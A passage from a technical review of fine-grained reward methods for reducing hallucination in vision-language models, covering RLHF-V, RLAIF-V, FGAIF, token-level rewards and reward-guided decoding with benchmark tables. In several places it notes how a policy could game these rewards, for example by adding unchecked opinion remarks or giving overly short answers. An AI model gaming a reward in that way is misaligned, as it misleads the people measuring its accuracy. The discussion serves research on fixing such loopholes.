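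Gunjal and colleagues used the labels to train reward models that score an answer one sentence at a time. A two-class model, which treated the "analysis" label as accurate, classified 79.2% of sentences correctly. A version that scored smaller segments reached 83.9%, but it used segment boundaries marked by the annotators, which new answers don't have.

The two-class model gave very high scores to analysis, probably because a remark about the mood of a scene is easy to recognise as not being a visual error. A policy could have raised its score by adding such remarks. Gunjal and colleagues therefore switched to a model with analysis as a third class and used it to choose among InstructBLIP's answers. People judged the results on 50 new images, without counting analysis. The truthful share of the text was 71% in InstructBLIP's ordinary answers, 87% in the answers the model scored highest out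 of 64 and 53% in those it scored lowest.

Gunjal and colleagues also trained InstructBLIP directly, with a version of DPO that makes accurate segments more likely and inaccurate ones less likely. This raised the truthful share to 83% when the training ignored analysis, but left it at 70% when analysis counted as bad. InstructBLIP often ends a description with a sentence of analysis, and they suspect that penalising this sentence made the model keep writing past the point where it could describe the image accurately. They also noticed that descriptions became slightly more generic after training.

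### Correcting them

M-HalDetect's labels mark errors but don't correct them. For RLHF-V, annotators rewrote the false segments and left the rest unchanged. They corrected about 1,400 answers from Muffin, a VLM with a 13-billion-parameter language model. The answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections. Of the corrections, 41% concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers. The original and corrected answers in each pair therefore share most of their wording.

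The training loss is DPO with more weight on the corrected words. In place of an answer's ordinary log-probability, it uses

log π(answer) = (1/N) × [ Σ log p(unchanged tokens) + γ × Σ log p(corrected tokens) ]

where N is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of corrected ones. Yu and colleagues set γ to 5. In an answer with 20 unchanged tokens and 4 corrected ones, N is 40 and the corrected tokens carry half the weight, compared with a sixth in ordinary DPO.

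On Object HalBench, the share of detailed descriptions that mentioned an absent object fell from 50.5% for Muffin to 12.2% for RLHF-V. On MHumanEval, a set of 146 questions and descriptions in which people look for errors of every kind, the share of answers with a hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5%. The paper's headline figure of 34.8% is the relative reduction in object hallucinations alone on MHumanEval, from 33.6% to 21.9%.

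The corrections account for only part of this fall. Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned Muffin on VQAv2, a set of short questions with human answers, and that alone lowered the overall rate to 65.1%, about half of the total fall. It didn't lower the rate for objects, so that improvement probably came from the corrections. The extra weight on corrected words made little difference. Ordinary DPO on the same pairs gave 57.5%, or about three more answers with an error. This is expected because the unchanged words appear in both answers and largely cancel in the DPO loss.

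Trained on only 200 corrected answers, the model hallucinated about as often as one trained on 2,200 whole-answer comparisons from LLaVA-RLHF. However, the corrections also had the advantage of addressing Muffin's own mistakes, while the comparisons were of another model's answers.

### RLAIF-V replaces the annotators with a model

People are slow and expensive, and a new policy makes new mistakes. *RLAIF-V* describes a way to get similar labels from an open VLM:

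1. **Sample.** The policy writes several answers to one prompt with the same settings and different random seeds, so the answers differ little in style.
2. **Split.** A small language model breaks each answer into separate factual claims and leaves out opinions.
3. **Ask.** It turns each claim into a yes/no question. A labeller, which is an open VLM, looks at the image and gives a probability to "yes" and to "no".
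4. **Combine.** An answer's score is minus the number of claims for which "no" is more probable than "yes".
5. **Pair.** If one answer scores higher than another, it becomes the preferred answer in a pair. The researchers keep at most two pairs per prompt.
6. **Train and repeat.** DPO trains the policy on the pairs. The updated policy then writes new answers to new prompts, and the labeller checks those.

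The researchers ran four rounds with 4,000 prompts each. Checking took far more computing time than training. For the 7B policy, collecting the data took 48 hours on eight A100 chips, and training took 6 hours.

Take the woman holding a black phone to her ear under a sign that reads "Bakery", and suppose that the policy writes "A woman sitting on a bench is talking on a black phone under a sign that reads 'Bakery'." The labeller's probabilities are invented:

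| Question | Yes | No | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a woman talking on a phone? | 0.97 | 0.02 | Accepted |
| Is the phone black? | 0.85 | 0.13 | Accepted |
| Does the sign read "Bakery"? | 0.90 | 0.08 | Accepted |
| Is the woman sitting on a bench? | 0.21 | 0.76 | Rejected |

The first answer scores −1 because the labeller rejects one claim, the one about the bench. A second answer has the woman standing instead of sitting, and the labeller accepts all four of its claims, so it scores 0 and is preferred. A judge with an informativeness bias might have rewarded the first answer for mentioning the bench.

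Suppose a third answer reads "A woman is on the phone." It also scores 0, so it beats the first answer. It ties with the second, even though it leaves out the sign and the phone's colour, because the method doesn't reward true detail. To keep the policy from just learning to give short answers, the researchers discard pairs with very short preferred answers until the preferred and rejected answers differ in length by less than one word on average.

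Scoring by the number of rejected claims worked better than scoring by their share, although the share might seem fairer to long answers. An answer with two false claims out of ten has twice as many errors as the answer with the bench, but a lower share of errors (20% against 25%). Policies trained on the share mentioned an absent object in 27.1% of descriptions, compared with 13.3% for those trained on the count.

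### Hallucination before and after

The table gives the percentage of answers with a hallucination. MHumanEval relies on human judgment and MMHal-Bench on GPT-4.

| Policy | Labeller | Object HalBench | MHumanEval | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | No training | 54.5 | 67.1 | 63.5 |
| | LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 10.5 | 44.5 | 32.3 |
| OmniLMM 12B | No training | 19.4 | 52.7 | 36.5 |
| | Itself | 4.5 | 35.6 | 32.3 |
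| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | No training | 12.6 | 53.4 | 34.4 |
| GPT-4V | Unknown | 13.6 | 45.9 | 28.1 |

For the 7B model, the hallucination rate fell by 81% on Object HalBench but by only 34% in human evaluation. Object HalBench checks long descriptions for hallucinated common objects, while the human judges also counted wrong positions, wrong numbers and other errors. They still found at least one error in more than a third of the answers from each trained model.

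On all three tests, the trained 7B policy hallucinated less than the model that had labelled its answers. This is possible because the labeller only had to answer yes/no questions when labelling, while its scores in the table come from writing whole answers.

### Claims against whole answers

To test whether splitting answers into claims helped, the researchers had LLaVA-NeXT score each answer as a whole and trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the same amount of data. They also tried GPT-4V's labels from VLFeedback and claim-by-claim labels from the smaller OmniLMM.

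| Labels | People agree with the preference (%) | Object HalBench (%) | AMBER yes/no accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 54.5 | 73.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, whole answers | 66.7 | 53.1 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4V, whole answers | 92.3 | 37.9 | 72.8 |
| OmniLMM, claims | 90.0 | 33.0 | 75.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, claims | 96.7 | 20.6 | 80.5 |

Training on LLaVA-NeXT's claim labels cut the hallucination rate by more than half, while training on the same model's whole-answer labels barely helped. The claim labels also worked better than GPT-4V's labels from VLFeedback, but that comparison is less controlled because the answers differ too.

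The agreement figures are less reliable than they look. A pair counts as correct if people thought the preferred answer was at least as good as the other, so ties raise them. All the figures for LLaVA-NeXT and OmniLMM are also multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that the sample may have been as small as 30 pairs.

The prompt for whole answers covered helpfulness as well as truth, while the yes/no questions covered only truth. Some of the improvement might therefore come from the narrower question rather than from splitting the answer into claims. Scoring whole answers on truth alone would have settled this.

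The sampling step also matters. In a separate experiment on RLHF-V's prompts, training on RLAIF-V's pairs reduced the hallucination rate on Object HalBench to 10.1%. When the researchers replaced the preferred answers with human-corrected ones, the rate was 25.7%, even though the corrected answers were more accurate. They suspect that the human text introduced superficial patterns for the policy to learn. That would fit the high accuracy of text-only reward models on RLHF-V's pairs.

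### A model that checks its own answers

OmniLMM improved by learning from its own verdicts, probably because a model is more accurate about a picture when it answers a short question than when it writes a long description. *FGAIF* (Jing and Du, 2024) gives the same reason for using a VLM as a checker. OmniLMM seems to have learned to write what it could already verify. Its accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions barely changed in training (from 86.5% to 88.0%), while its hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell by three quarters.

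If so, self-labelling can't correct an error that the model also makes when asked directly. Suppose the encoder blurs the bakery's sign, so that the model writes "Brewery" and then answers "yes" when asked whether the sign reads "Brewery". The answer loses no points for the false claim. A sample that said "Bakery" might lose a point for it, and DPO would then train the policy toward the mistake. LLaVA-RLHF's reward model had the same weakness, and splitting the answer into claims doesn't remove it.

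There is a hint of this in results on RefoMB, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares each answer with GPT-4V's. On its larger split, OmniLMM's win rate for truthfulness rose from 45.4% to 54.8% after it trained on its own labels, but on questions about text in images the rate fell from 33.9% to 32.1%. LLaVA-1.5-7B, with a different and larger model as labeller, improved on the same questions from 33.9% to 37.5%. This is weak evidence, because there were only 28 of these questions and OmniLMM did improve on the 11 text questions in the smaller split.

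Choosing a labeller from another model family might help, but not if it is worse at interpreting images. OmniLMM's labels were worse for training the policy, LLaVA-1.5-7B, than those of LLaVA-NeXT, a larger model from the policy's own family. A useful test would compare labellers that are equally accurate overall but differ in how many errors they share with the policy.

Self-checking can also work without retraining the policy. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward*, found that LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinates most at the start of a new phrase. They had the model judge its own phrases, trained a small CLIP-based reward model on those judgements, and used it to score the model's output during generation. When a phrase scores too low, the system tries another opening word or steers the model more strongly away from likely hallucinations.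 This cut the hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 46.3% to 10.1%, close to RLAIF-V's result, but the supervision came from the same model and so shares its limits.

### Separate rewards for objects, attributes and relations

RLAIF-V checks claims one by one and then adds up the results, so the policy never learns which claim was false. FGAIF keeps that information. ChatGPT splits each part of a sentence into facts about objects, attributes and relations, and LLaVA 1.5 checks them against the image. Jing and Du used these labels to train three reward models, one for each type of fact. During PPO, the policy gets a reward at the end of each part:

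reward = −(w₁ × object error + w₂ × attribute error + w₃ × relation error)

They started from the 7B LLaVA model used for LLaVA-RLHF and compared the three reward models with a single reward model that scored the whole answer and was also trained on AI labels.

| Training | CHAIR (%) | MMHal-Bench answers with a hallucination (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 4.8 | 67 |
| One reward for the whole answer | 4.7 | 60 |
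| Three rewards | 3.9 | 36 |
| Three rewards, minus objects | 4.7 | 56 |
| Three rewards, minus attributes | 4.1 | 45 |
| Three rewards, minus relations | 4.2 | 44 |

The single reward hardly helped, as in LLaVA-RLHF, and the object reward mattered most. The experiment splits the reward by error type and also gives rewards throughout the answer instead of at the end, so it can't separate the effects of these two changes. Testing one reward model that scores each part of the answer for any kind of error would show how much the split contributes.

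### Rewards for single tokens

*TLDR* (Fu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) gives feedback on individual tokens. A language model that cannot see the images inserts errors into correct captions and answers, for example by changing "one duck is swimming" to "four ducks are swimming". Comparing the two texts shows which tokens changed, so the labels need no annotator. The reward model learns to give each token a probability of being right, and it rejects an answer if any token's probability is below one half.

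On whole answers, this model was only slightly better than a scorer trained on the same data with one label per answer (83.1% against 81.1% with a 3B model, and 88.2% against 86.7% with an 11B one). Its token accuracy was at least 98.6%, but over 95% of the tokens were correct to begin with. Its average precision for finding the incorrect tokens, a stricter measure, was only 41 to 46 out of 100.

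The main advantage of fine-grained feedback is that it shows where the error is. Fu and colleagues took 60 captions by three VLMs that the reward model had flagged and asked the VLMs to correct them. People judged 27 captions improved and 5 worse when the bad tokens were marked, compared with 8 improved and 5 worse when they were not. Human annotators took 33 seconds to fix a caption with the marks and 111 seconds without them.

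Inserted errors may not represent real ones well, though. The reward model flagged 25 of 800 captions by GPT-4V, about 3%, whereas Yu and colleagues' annotators found hallucinations in 45.9% of GPT-4V's answers. The images and questions were different, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the reward model misses many natural errors. *HalLoc* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2025) offers a larger resource for this problem, with 150,000 samples labelled by token and type of hallucination, and a detector that outputs confidence levels.

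Other work gets token rewards without having to label errors. *Token Preference Optimization with Self-Calibrated Visual-Anchored Rewards for Hallucination Mitigation* (Gu, Wang and colleagues) compares each token's probability given the real image with its probability given a corrupted one to find the words that depend on the image. But a word can depend on the image and still be wrong. The same limitation applies to VES, the entropy signal in *VES-RFT*.

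### What splitting leaves out

Splitting an answer into claims can lose the connections between them. From "The sign is lit because the bakery is open", a splitter might produce "Is the sign lit?" and "Is the bakery open?" The answer to both may be yes even if the sign is lit for another reason. Pronouns can also become ambiguous, since "Is she wearing a hat?" has no clear answer for a picture of two women. RLAIF-V prompts for self-contained sentences to prevent this, and FGAIF's relation facts preserve some of the links between objects.

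The splitter leaves out opinions, so they are never checked. A policy can therefore add remarks about a cosy atmosphere without penalty, the same loophole that Gunjal and colleagues found in their two-class reward model.

The yes/no questions also don't test whether the answer addresses what the user asked. The long description of a balloon that misled GPT-4o as a judge never mentions what fills the balloon, yet it could pass every check. On RefoMB's smaller split, OmniLMM after RLAIF-V beat GPT-4V on truthfulness 58.1% of the time but on overall quality only 28.3% of the time. Training didn't cause this gap, and the overall figure rose from 18.5%, but a policy can still become much more truthful than a rival and remain less useful.

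*Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) applies claim checking to written reasoning, where context matters more. Its reward model, Perceval, extracts the claims about the image from a chain of reasoning, compares each with the image and returns the false ones for use in reinforcement learning. This could catch invented evidence that a reward based only on the final answer misses. Perceval does not check the logic between the claims, which is left to other parts of the reward.

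### Fewer false objects or more true ones

Most of these rewards penalise false claims and give no credit for true ones, so short answers are safest. In Jing and Du's comparison, InstructBLIP had the lowest CHAIR score, which they attribute to its short answers. The usual terms for avoiding false claims and including true ones are precision (the share of mentioned objects that are really there) and recall or coverage, which AMBER measures as Cover.

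Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*, turned the balance into a setting that the user can adjust. The policy stays as it is. It writes 30 candidates for the next sentence, two reward models score them, the best one joins the answer, and the process repeats. The score is

score = w × precision reward + (1 − w) × recall reward

The precision reward comes from a small VLM trained on preference pairs about hallucination. The recall reward uses an object detector and counts how many of the detected objects the text mentions. Suppose one candidate scores 0.9 for precision and 0.4 for recall, and another scores 0.6 and 0.8. The first wins if only precision counts (w = 1), but the second wins by 0.70 to 0.65 if precision and recall are weighted equally (w = 0.5).

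These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Decoding | MSCOCO, mentioned objects that are absent (%) | MSCOCO recall (%) | AMBER Hal (%) | AMBER Cover (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.1 | 81.3 | 31.8 | 49.3 |
| w = 1 | 4.5 | 76.0 | 15.9 | 52.4 |
| w = 0.5 | 5.3 | 78.6 | 25.4 | 60.8 |
| w = 0.25 | 7.7 | 81.6 | 37.7 | 63.8 |
| w = 0 | 24.2 | 85.2 | 65.0 | 64.3 |

As w falls from 1 to 0, every gain in coverage comes with more false objects. On AMBER, the last step raises Hal by 27 points and Cover by only half a point. But compared with ordinary decoding, it is possible to reduce false objects without losing coverage. Setting w = 0.25 halves the share of false objects on MSCOCO and leaves recall unchanged, and w = 1 improves both Hal and Cover on AMBER. Each answer then takes about 15 seconds instead of 1.4.

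Scoring each sentence was also much more efficient than scoring finished answers. Choosing among five candidates for each sentence produced fewer hallucinated objects than choosing among 30 complete answers. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends this approach to individual tokens, using a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model to guide the choice of each one.

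For RLAIF-V, the evidence on brevity is fairly reassuring. Zhang and colleagues list AMBER results in which it lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's Hal from 36.4% to 16.0%, and Cover only from 51.0% to 50.2%. Their own method lowered Cover slightly more, to 48.2%. The length filter presumably helps. A bias towards short answers did appear when the RLAIF-V researchers used their trained 12B model as a reward model to choose among 64 answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B. Its choices were 7.7 words shorter than average, but 3.9 words longer than average once the researchers divided each score by the answer's length.

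However, RLAIF-V's pairs made results worse when Mañas and colleagues added 83,000 of them to the roughly 40,000 pairs used to train their precision reward. With w = 0.5, the share of false objects on MSCOCO rose from 5.3% to 7.8%, and recall fell by a point.
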